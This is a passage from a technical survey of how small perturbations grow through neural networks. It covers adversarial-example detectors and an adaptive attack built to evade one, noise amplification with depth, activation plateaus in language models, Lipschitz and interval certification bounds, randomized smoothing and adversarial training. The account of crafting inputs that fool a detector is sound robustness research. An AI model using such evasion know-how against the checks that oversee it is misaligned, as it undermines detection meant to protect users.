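The jump has no fixed location, and part of the pattern may come from the dimension correction. A standard ResNet-18 computes its logits from 512 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 10 labels, so the correction alone multiplies A_k by about 51 at that transition. The factor is about 5 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and about a half for ImageNet, which has 1,000. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the largest jump usually fell at this transition. The factor cancels when A_k is compared with a benign limit for the same transition, so it affects the 70 percent figure but not the 87.5 percent figure.

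The 70 percent figure also comes from adding the ratios, which should be multiplied. If four transitions have ratios of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 57 percent of the sum but accounts for three of the six doublings, or half the growth.

Flipped photographs are also a weak benign comparison. A flip changes most of a photograph's pixels, so d_0 is already large and later layers can't multiply it as much. Random noise is a fairer comparison. When Yun and colleagues set a threshold using noise alone, with 5 percent false alarms, a score that combined the largest A_k with a test of the logits caught 79.8 percent of attacks, compared with 96.1 percent when the threshold was based on crops alone. So attacks still differ from benign changes when flips and crops are excluded, but by less.

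The share of attacked images that exceeded a limit also depended on the type of attack. Almost every PGD image did, compared with about 76 percent of Carlini-Wagner images and 80 percent of images from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Yun and colleagues call their assumption an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting.

### The detector and attackers who know it

A deployed classifier receives only one version of each image, so a detector can't compute A_k. Yun and colleagues instead train small networks, on clean images only, to reconstruct the activations of intermediate layers from those of the last hidden layer. The reconstruction errors are fairly even across layers for clean images, while several attacks produce large errors at one or a few layers. The first of their two scores combines the average error with how concentrated the errors are in particular layers.

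The second score covers the logits, which have no later layer to reconstruct them from. The detector applies slight transformations, also learned from clean images, and measures how much the output changes compared with the intermediate activations. It then converts both scores to a common scale, adds their squares and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced the ResNet-110 classifier's accuracy to zero. With the detector set to flag 5 percent of clean images, the combined system flagged or correctly classified 99.3 percent of the attacked images. Using the combined system lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.5 to 88.7 percent.

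That attacker didn't know about the detector. Yun and colleagues then ran an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a low detector score. The share of images on which the system withstood the attack fell to between 21 and 23 percent. Flagging a quarter of clean images raised it to between 44 and 54 percent, compared with about 19 percent for two other detectors.

Evading the detector partly conflicts with causing a classification error. In 99.8 percent of 1,000 attacked images, the direction that lowered the reconstruction score pointed partly against the one that increased the classification error. Still, most attacks designed with knowledge of the detector succeeded. With an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstood the same attack on about 93 percent of images, so the detector seems more useful as an addition to a robust classifier than as a replacement for one.

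The detector also reacts to harmless changes it wasn't calibrated for. It flagged 79 percent of pixelated images and 35 percent of noisy ones at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent. Recalibrating on images of the same kind brought both rates down to about 5 percent.

### Noise at every layer

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, a single-author study from September 2026, measures disturbances that arise inside the network, as rounding errors do. Random noise enters at every weight matrix and at every activation about to be multiplied by one, while the network's input stays clean. Its size η is relative to the typical size of the values it disturbs. If z are the clean logits and z̃ the disturbed ones, the amplification for small η is

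G = (1/η) × √( E‖z̃ − z‖² / E‖z‖² )

With G = 5, noise of 1 percent everywhere changes the logits by about 5 percent of their size. The reported results use a version of G based on the output probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the prediction.

The noise at different places is independent, so the squared effects add up. For a network of D layers whose residual branches are multiplied by s, Tarawneh derives

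G² ≈ G_0² + κs²D

where G_0² comes from the first and last layers and κ depends on the architecture. The derivation assumes that later layers neither enlarge nor shrink a relative disturbance. For a network without residual connections (s = 1), G then grows as the square root of depth, an exponent of 0.5. Setting s = 1/√D makes G independent of depth.

In small fully connected networks, Tarawneh measured an exponent of 0.55 without residual connections, 0.29 with residual branches scaled by a fixed s = 1/√8, and −0.06 with s = 1/√D, where D is the number of layers. The two residual designs are identical at 8 layers, where accuracy fell halfway to chance at a noise level of 0.38. At 64 layers, that noise level was 0.20 with fixed scaling and 0.41 with depth scaling. Residual connections therefore kept deeper networks from becoming less robust to noise only when their branches were scaled with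 depth.

Most trained image networks in the study didn't amplify perturbations more with depth. The exponent was −0.03 for a plain convolutional network and −0.06 for a standard vision transformer, which is built like a language model but takes image patches as input. Normalisation helps to explain the transformer's result. It rescales the input to each branch, so the branches keep adding contributions of similar size to a total that grows with depth. Layer l therefore contributes only about 1/l to G², and over 50 layers these contributions add up to about 4.5 instead of 50.

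Training with noise can also make networks shrink errors instead of amplifying them. In the fully connected networks without residual connections, each layer multiplied the incoming error by 1.01 to 1.05. In networks trained with the same kind of error, the factor was 0.96 to 0.98. If these factors held over 24 layers, an error would end up at 1.3 to 3.2 times its original size without noise training and 0.4 to 0.6 times with it.

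Among the GPT-2 language models, G fell from 7.3 at 12 layers to 3.4 at 48, and the tolerable noise doubled. The deeper models are also wider, so depth may not be the cause. G should be the same for any small noise level η, but in two small models from the Pythia family it was 1.6 and 1.9 times as high with 0.2 percent noise as with 1 percent. Like χ, G describes only random noise.

### Where the perturbation enters

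Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, added noise to the hidden layers during training, using the gradient to choose noise that would raise the loss. VGG-16 became most robust when only its first four layers received noise. Adding noise to a single layer helped less the deeper that layer was. The resulting network classified 91.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly when they were clean and 28.9 percent under PGD attack. Ordinary adversarial training gave higher accuracy under attack, at 41.4 percent, but lower accuracy on clean images, at 83.1 percent.

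To explain the effect of depth, Liu and colleagues bound the change in the output by a sum like the one for rounding errors, in which the earliest noise passes through the most weight matrices. But passing through more matrices increases the effect only if the layers amplify errors. In a 13-layer network where each layer multiplies errors by 1.1, an error at the first layer ends up 3.1 times as large as an equal error at the last. If each layer multiplies errors by 0.9, the first-layer error ends up 0.28 times as large.

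The experiments don't settle which of these applies, because they measure the benefit of training with noise rather than how far a disturbance travels. Adding noise to an early layer also affects how every later layer is trained, which could produce the same ranking whether or not the disturbance grows.

### Plateaus in language models

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) tests how a language model's output responds to changes in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that the residual connections carry from layer to layer. It gradually changes the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another and records the output. The output barely changes for much of the way and then changes quickly at a boundary. Small changes within such a stable region have little effect, and dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

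A Jacobian predicts poorly here. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))), where t is the fraction of the way from the first prompt to the second. Moving from t = 0 to t = 0.2 changes the output by about 0.002, but moving from t = 0.4 to t = 0.6 changes it by 0.76. The slope at t = 0 predicts a change of less than 0.001 over the whole distance, but the actual change is almost 1.

Networks with random weights had no such regions, so the mean-field theory of untrained networks doesn't cover them. The boundaries between regions sharpened during training and were sharper in larger models. The regions are much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. The path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of internal units changed sign along the path.

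Other researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures the plateau's width by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the response past a threshold. By default, the paper rotates the activation at layer 2 and measures the response at the second-to-last layer, because earlier work had found that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers in between. That finding fits the idea that later layers correct small errors, and the paper argues that the correction depends on which features the rotation affects.

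Other experiments found that a perturbation's direction matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes two that used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. Gurnee found that replacing an early activation with its imperfect reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lindsey found that removing a feature did much more harm than doubling it, even though both change the activation by the same amount.

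*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a vector to the residual stream and compares the stream, layer by layer, with that of an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively damps the disturbance.

The rise in similarity is weak evidence for damping, because the stream may grow. If a push is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the stream with and without the push is 0.71. If the stream then grows fivefold while the push stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.98 without any damping. The exponential decay is better evidence, because growth of the stream can't cause it. But later layers could have turned part of the push into other directions, which this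 measure doesn't capture.

*Detecting the Disturbance* also uses damping to help explain why vectors added at late layers failed to influence the output. But a vector added early passes through more layers, so damping should weaken it more. The paper's other explanation, that too few layers remain to act on a vector added late, fits the result better.

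## Upper bounds on the growth, and certified robustness

Experiments cover only the perturbations that someone has tried. Proving that no perturbation of a given size changes a label requires an upper bound on growth that holds for every perturbation of that size. Many such bounds start from the Lipschitz constant.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so

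‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The norms here are L2 norms unless the text names another. The constant of a weighted sum Wx + b is the spectral norm ‖W‖, because the outputs for x and y differ by W(x − y). ReLU has a constant of 1.

If a function g takes the output of f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖

Repeating this step for a ReLU network with n layers gives the product-of-norms bound:

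L ≤ ‖W_1‖ × ‖W_2‖ × … × ‖W_n‖

Other activation functions contribute their own constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects some of the published values. The sigmoid's constant, for example, is 1/4, but earlier work gave 1. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 makes the bound about a million times too large.

A bound on L gives each input a certified radius, a distance within which a proof guarantees that the prediction stays the same. Suppose the network gives label i the highest logit, and j is any other label. If the logits change by a vector v, the gap between the two changes by v_i − v_j, which is at most √2 ‖v‖. A perturbation δ changes the logits by at most L‖δ‖, so it can't close the gap while

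‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L)

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result geometrically. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant L = 10, the certified radius is 2/(10√2), or about 0.14.

That guarantee is small for an image. A perturbation of 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph changes each input by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

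The constant L means little without the margin, because multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. For a given network, the radius is inversely proportional to the bound on L, so a bound that is 100 times too large gives a radius 100 times smaller than the exact constant would.

### Why the product of norms is loose

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compared the product bound with near-exact values in networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. Having only two inputs let them compute the Jacobian on a fine grid and take the largest spectral norm. The table also includes SeqLip, their own tighter bound.

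| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is 5 times the grid value at four layers and about 1,100 times at ten. One cause is misalignment, as in the earlier three-layer example, where the bound was 8 but no perturbation grew by more than a factor of 2. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that when each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest, and these directions are random, each activation layer lowers the achievable growth relative to the product bound by a factor of about π. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the bound would be about 97 times too large. SeqLip accounts for some of this misalignment by treating neighbouring layers in pairs.

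For AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that the product bound is far above the true Lipschitz constant, but a grid search can't confirm this because images have too many pixels.

Another cause of looseness is that some ReLU units are never active together. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

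The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, and the product of these norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant. The bound is too high because it allows for both hidden units passing on a change at once, when at least one is always off.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant means finding the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. A layer with 300 ReLU units has up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive units, and each can have a different Jacobian. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, by choosing weights for which computing the constant also solves a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant of every such network in polynomial time.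 The constant can still be computed exactly for small networks, and the result doesn't rule out good approximations.

### Tighter bounds from LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues developed LipSDP, which gives tighter bounds. It uses the fact that when a ReLU unit's weighted sum changes, its output moves in the same direction and by no more than the sum does. If the sum changes by s and the output by p, then p(s − p) ≥ 0.

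The two-unit network shows how this helps. Let x change by d, so the two weighted sums change by d and −d, and let the outputs change by p and q. The inequalities are p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0, and adding them gives p² + q² ≤ d(p − q). The network's output changes by p + q, and therefore

(p + q)² = 2(p² + q²) − (p − q)² ≤ 2d(p − q) − (p − q)² ≤ d²

The output can't change by more than the input does, so the bound is 1, which is exact. In a larger network, LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a separate weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest bound on L. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

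LipSDP isn't always exact. If the second unit's output is subtracted instead of added, the network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. The true constant is still 1, but the inequalities constrain each unit separately and don't rule out both being active. They therefore allow p = d and q = −d, which would change the output by 2d, so the bound is 2.

This example also weakens some of the evidence for LipSDP's accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues found that their bounds for networks trained on MNIST were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. But for the network that computes x, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The norm is a valid lower bound only if some input can put all the units at full slope at once.

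The most elaborate variant, LipSDP-Network, adds inequalities for pairs of units, but these can be false. Each requires the difference between the two units' output changes to lie between zero and the difference between the changes in their weighted sums. If one weighted sum rises from 0 to 1 and the other from −2 to −1, both rise by 1, so the inequality requires the outputs to change by the same amount. But one output rises by 1 and the other doesn't change. A bound that relies on such an inequality isn't guaranteed to hold. LipSDP-Neuron avoids this problem by using only the inequalities for single units.

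LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. For a network with 500 layers of 100 units each, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds for the pieces. This also took about 12 minutes, but the multiplication brings back some of the looseness of the product of the layers' norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even the later, faster versions scale much worse than multiplying norms.

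### Self-attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use self-attention, for which no product bound exists. Self-attention compares each token's vector with the vectors of all the tokens by taking dot products. The softmax function converts these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the token is a weighted average over all the tokens.

Suppose each token is a single number, all the weight matrices equal 1, and the three tokens are t, R and −R. At t = 0, all of the first token's dot products are zero, so its three attention weights are equal and its output is 0. As t rises, the attention weights shift towards R. The slope of the output at t = 0 is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

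Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, trace the problem to the case where a token's vector is zero, because its attention weights then stay equal however far apart the other tokens are. The paper proposes computing the weights from distances instead of dot products. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant if the same matrix produces the queries and the keys, the two sets of vectors that attention compares.

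Standard attention does have a bound when the inputs are limited in size. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) shows that, if no token's vector is longer than R, sensitivity to the query is at most R² multiplied by the norms of the weight matrices. In the example, R = 10 gives a bound of 100, and the true slope is 67. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs, which are therefore bounded.

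But a finite bound can still be too large to use. In *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data*, the bound for a change to the other tokens includes the factor e^(4‖A‖RR′), where A combines the query and key matrices and R′ limits the length of the query. If ‖A‖ is 1 and R and R′ are both 2, this factor is about 9 million. One of the bounds that Luo and colleagues review grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a context 100 times as long makes that bound about 10 times as large.

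Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design an attention layer that can't enlarge a change in the query. For a query x and context tokens y_j with softmax weights w_j, the layer outputs

x − η (w_1 A y_1 + w_2 A y_2 + …)

The Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors A y_j under the softmax weights. The same covariance made ordinary attention very sensitive to its input when the tokens were far apart. This layer subtracts it and limits the step size η to 2 divided by the largest possible ‖A y‖². The eigenvalues of ηC therefore lie between 0 and 2, and those of the Jacobian between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot amplify a change in x.

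Furuya and colleagues alternate these layers with feed-forward layers built on the same principle, so the whole stack has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for the query. They prove that such transformers can approximate any function with the corresponding Lipschitz limits on a bounded set of inputs. This shows what the architecture can represent, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good model.

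The constant of 1 also applies only while the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant is finite, but it depends on the input domain and the number of layers. A document altered by an attacker is part of the context, so the constant of 1 doesn't apply to that change.

### Training networks to have a small bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. One method, spectral normalisation, divides a matrix by its largest singular value. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly reduces the singular values that are too large. They designed the soft cap for Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the cap can always cancel the growth from one update.

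They first compared two small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45 percent accuracy on clean images. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with the common optimiser AdamW and ordinary weight decay.

These bounds use the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so multiplying by √(10/3,072), or 0.057, gives L2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435. With a margin of 2, the certified radii would be about 1.6 and 0.003.

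The real difference in radius is probably smaller, because the two networks have different margins. On clean images, the constrained network gave the correct label a lower average probability. Newhouse and colleagues note that dividing a classifier's logits by L reduces its constant to 1 without changing its robustness. They also attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, and the constrained one kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew, which is better evidence of robustness than the bounds alone.

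They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
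| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was far less accurate than the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2, reached a loss of 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn that this baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

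Even a bound of 10 guarantees little when words change. Newhouse and colleagues limit each token's initial vector to an RMS norm of 1, so replacing a token can move its vector by up to 2. The bound then allows the output to change by up to 20, which could easily alter the prediction.

Attention accounts for most of the exponent in the bound of 10^264. Newhouse and colleagues bound the size of the activations at each layer, then use these limits to bound the sensitivity of attention, which depends on the square of the activation size. With a weight limit of 16, the bound on the activations grows roughly 50-fold with each of the model's 12 pairs of attention and feed-forward layers. By a rough calculation, the squares of these growing bounds account for more than 200 of the 264 powers of ten.

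In a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, the largest activation was 160. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. The measurement supports this for activation size, which stayed many orders of magnitude below its bound, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because small outputs can still change quickly. For example, the function sin(1,000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The model's true constant may be much lower than 10^264, but how much lower can't be inferred from the largest activation.

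### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

A global constant has to hold for every possible input. Other methods certify one input at a time and consider only its neighbourhood, where many ReLU units stay on throughout or off throughout.

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and highest possible value for every unit, layer by layer. Take a classifier with two inputs, two hidden units and a logit margin m:

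h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.6

At the input (1, 1), the margin is 1.4. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.4, so both lie between 0.6 and 1.4. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.8 and 0.8. After ReLU, h₁ lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and h₂ between 0 and 0.8. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the method can't certify the label.

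The true margin, however, never drops below 0.6. For h₁ to be 1.2, both inputs must be 0.6, and then h₂ is 0 instead of 0.8. The intervals don't capture this connection between the two units. They are exact for a single weighted sum, but the errors can build up over later layers. The method takes only about twice the computation of an ordinary run of the network, and developers often train networks to have small interval bounds.

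Linear relaxation, which the CROWN family of methods uses, keeps some of the connection by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The second unit can be on or off. Between −0.8 and 0.8, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4

Substituting this into the margin gives

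m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.6, where it equals 0.2. The margin stays positive, so this method certifies the label that interval bounds couldn't.

In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the margin and works backwards, replacing each layer's units with linear bounds until only the inputs remain. The sign of a unit's coefficient determines whether its upper or lower bound is used. Several linear lower bounds are valid for a unit, and some CROWN-family methods search for the one that gives the best final bound.

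A verifier can get the exact answer by splitting the uncertain unit into two cases. The margin is 2x₂ − 0.6 if h₂ is active and x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 if it is inactive, and both are at least 0.6. With k uncertain units there can be up to 2^k cases, so tools use linear bounds to settle many cases at once and split only when they have to. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, compares how many such problems the tools solve within a time limit.

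### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, instead of following the perturbation through the layers. To classify an input, g runs f on many noisy copies of it and returns the label that f gives most often. Each copy has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ added to every entry.

Suppose f gives the leading label with probability p when the noise is centred on x. If the input moves by a distance r, the centre of the noise moves with it. In the worst case, the leading label occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary and the input moves straight towards that boundary. The probability of the label then falls to

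Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, the normal quantile. Any other arrangement of the labels leaves at least this much probability. The label is certain to stay in first place while its probability exceeds one half, which is true for

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the quantile is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. Luo and colleagues include randomized smoothing among methods based on Lipschitz bounds. It belongs there because Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. The formula contains no weight matrices, so it applies equally to deep networks and transformers.

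In practice, p must be estimated by sampling, and the certificate uses a high-confidence lower bound on p. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9. Every prediction therefore needs many runs of the network. The guarantee applies to g, not f, and has a small chance of being wrong.

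More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides details in the image, so p usually falls and the classifier makes more mistakes. The certificate is for L2 perturbations. On a small colour photograph, a radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to about 2.9/255 per input value, well below the 8/255 limit that many attacks use.

### Three ways to measure robustness

For a single input, attacks and proofs can bound the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.8 shows that the smallest size is at most 0.8. If a proof also shows that no perturbation up to size 0.5 changes the label, the smallest size lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

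Researchers usually measure robustness on a test set at a fixed perturbation limit. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack within that limit. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the limit changes the label.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. An attack changes the label of 250 of these, and a verifier certifies 600. Accuracy under attack is 65 percent and certified accuracy is 60 percent. The true share of images that withstand every allowed perturbation lies between these figures, because 50 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof. (Work on agents usually reports the attack success rate instead, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.)

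Better proofs can only raise the lower figure, while the upper one, accuracy under attack, can only fall as attacks get stronger. A high accuracy under attack may therefore just mean that the attack was weak. The detector in the previous section, for example, withstood almost every attack until Yun and colleagues designed one to evade it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, reduces this problem by running AutoAttack on every entry. Its rankings still measure accuracy under attack, so they don't certify robustness.

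Figures for different norms or perturbation limits can't be compared directly. On a small colour photograph, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 covers much smaller worst-case changes than accuracy under an attack that can change each input value by up to 8/255.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each batch of images to raise the loss, and the optimiser then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The network learns to keep its margin in the directions the attack finds.

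In the earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training gave higher accuracy under attack than adding noise to the hidden layers, but lower accuracy on clean images.

Fazlyab and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowers Lipschitz bounds. On MNIST, they compared ordinary training with PGD training and with a method that minimises a provable bound on the loss. Both robust methods produced smaller Lipschitz bounds, and all the networks reached at least 95 percent accuracy. Raising the perturbation limit used in training reduced both test accuracy and the Lipschitz bound. The networks in that comparison had only 50 hidden units and trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so larger networks or longer training might have lost less accuracy.

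Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if images with different labels lie close together. If two such images are a distance d apart, a classifier that labels both correctly can't be robust within a radius greater than d/2 around both, because the two regions would overlap. If the nearest images with different labels are much further apart than twice the required radius, the accuracy lost in training must come from something else, such as too little data or too small a network.

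Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack also takes about 11 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, because the attack runs the network forwards and backwards ten times and updating the weights takes one more run. Classifying an image afterwards takes no extra computation, whereas randomized smoothing runs the network many times for each image.

Adversarial training doesn't provide a certificate, because it only teaches the network to resist the perturbations that the training attack found. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the loss, often computed with interval bounds or a linear relaxation. This makes robustness easier to prove, but a loose bound also penalises the network for perturbations that could never change its answer, which can reduce accuracy further.

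## How a small change in the input changes generated text

A perturbation that passes through all of a language model's layers directly changes only the logits. The generated text changes only if the perturbation reaches the position where the model predicts the next token and is large enough there to change which token is selected.

### From one token to the later ones

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In most language models, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. If token 40 of a 1,000-token prompt changes, the vectors of tokens 1 to 39 stay the same at every layer. The vectors of tokens 41 to 1,000 can all change in the first layer. From the second layer on, the change can also travel indirectly, for example from token 40 to token 300 and then to token 1,000.

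In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) bound the total effect by adding up all such paths. Each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it, multiplied by a constant that covers everything else the layers do. If token 300 gives token 40 a weight of 0.2, and token 1,000 gives token 300 a weight of 0.1, that path contributes 0.02 times the constant.

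Models keep many of their attention weights small by attending mostly to the first token, which is often a marker that only signals the start of the text. In a typical prompt, this marker receives almost 80 percent of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B. Barbero and colleagues changed single words in prompts for a smaller model, Gemma 7B, such as replacing "greatest" with "best". The change affected the model's activations much more when they removed the marker. But a model trained with the marker may also behave oddly without it for other reasons, so the comparison could overstate how much the marker reduces the effect of a changed word.

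A long context can dilute a change. Suppose every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, with no residual connections, and the first token's vector changes by 1. After one layer, token 1,000 has changed by 1/1,000. In the second layer, token 1,000 averages the first-layer changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, so its own change rises to about 0.0075. It keeps growing and is almost exactly 1 after 32 layers, because repeated averaging makes every token nearly identical to the first. A change to a token in the middle of the prompt would have almost disappeared by then.

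Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove a limit on this effect. In a given transformer with L layers, changing one token other than the last moves the final output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where n is the length of the input and C depends only on the model. This approaches zero as n grows, but for a 32-layer model it starts to fall only at about 3 × 10^13 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any dilution at the lengths people use.

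Attention dilutes a token's influence when it is spread over many tokens, but it can also concentrate on one relevant token. If that token's attention score is 10 higher than each of the others, softmax gives it 96 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens and still 18 percent among 100,000. A model that answers questions about a long contract needs this ability, since one changed digit in the price should change the answer.

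### The threshold at the next token

Suppose the two highest logits are 5.0 and 4.9. A perturbation that lowers the first by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 makes them 4.94 and 4.96. Greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, now picks the other token. With shifts of 0.04, the logits become 4.96 and 4.94, so the choice stays the same and the text doesn't change.

Under greedy decoding, a perturbation changes the next token exactly when another token's logit rises, relative to the leading token's, by more than the gap between them (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*). Raising both logits by 3 therefore doesn't change which is higher. A perturbation that lands on one of the activation plateaus described earlier hardly changes the logits.

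Software can also draw the next token at random, using the probabilities that softmax computes from the logits. If the two tokens above are the only candidates, the first starts with a probability of 52.5 percent. Shifts of 0.06 lower this to 49.5 percent, so the same random number gives a different token in 3 percent of draws. Shifts of 0.04 change the token in 2 percent of draws. Random sampling therefore has no threshold that a shift must exceed to change the text, though small shifts rarely change it.

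Once two runs generate different tokens, the disturbance is no longer small, because each run takes its own token as input on the next call and continues a different text. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by up to about 0.4 percent, while replacing a token replaces its whole initial vector. If the old and new vectors have the same length and are at right angles, the change is 141 percent of that length, about 350 times the largest relative change from rounding.

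### Different text from the same prompt

Rounding differences are the cleanest evidence of this process, because the prompt is identical and nobody is attacking the model. They arise because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078. Adding 1 to either small number first gives a total of exactly 1, because each small number is lost to rounding when added to 1 separately.

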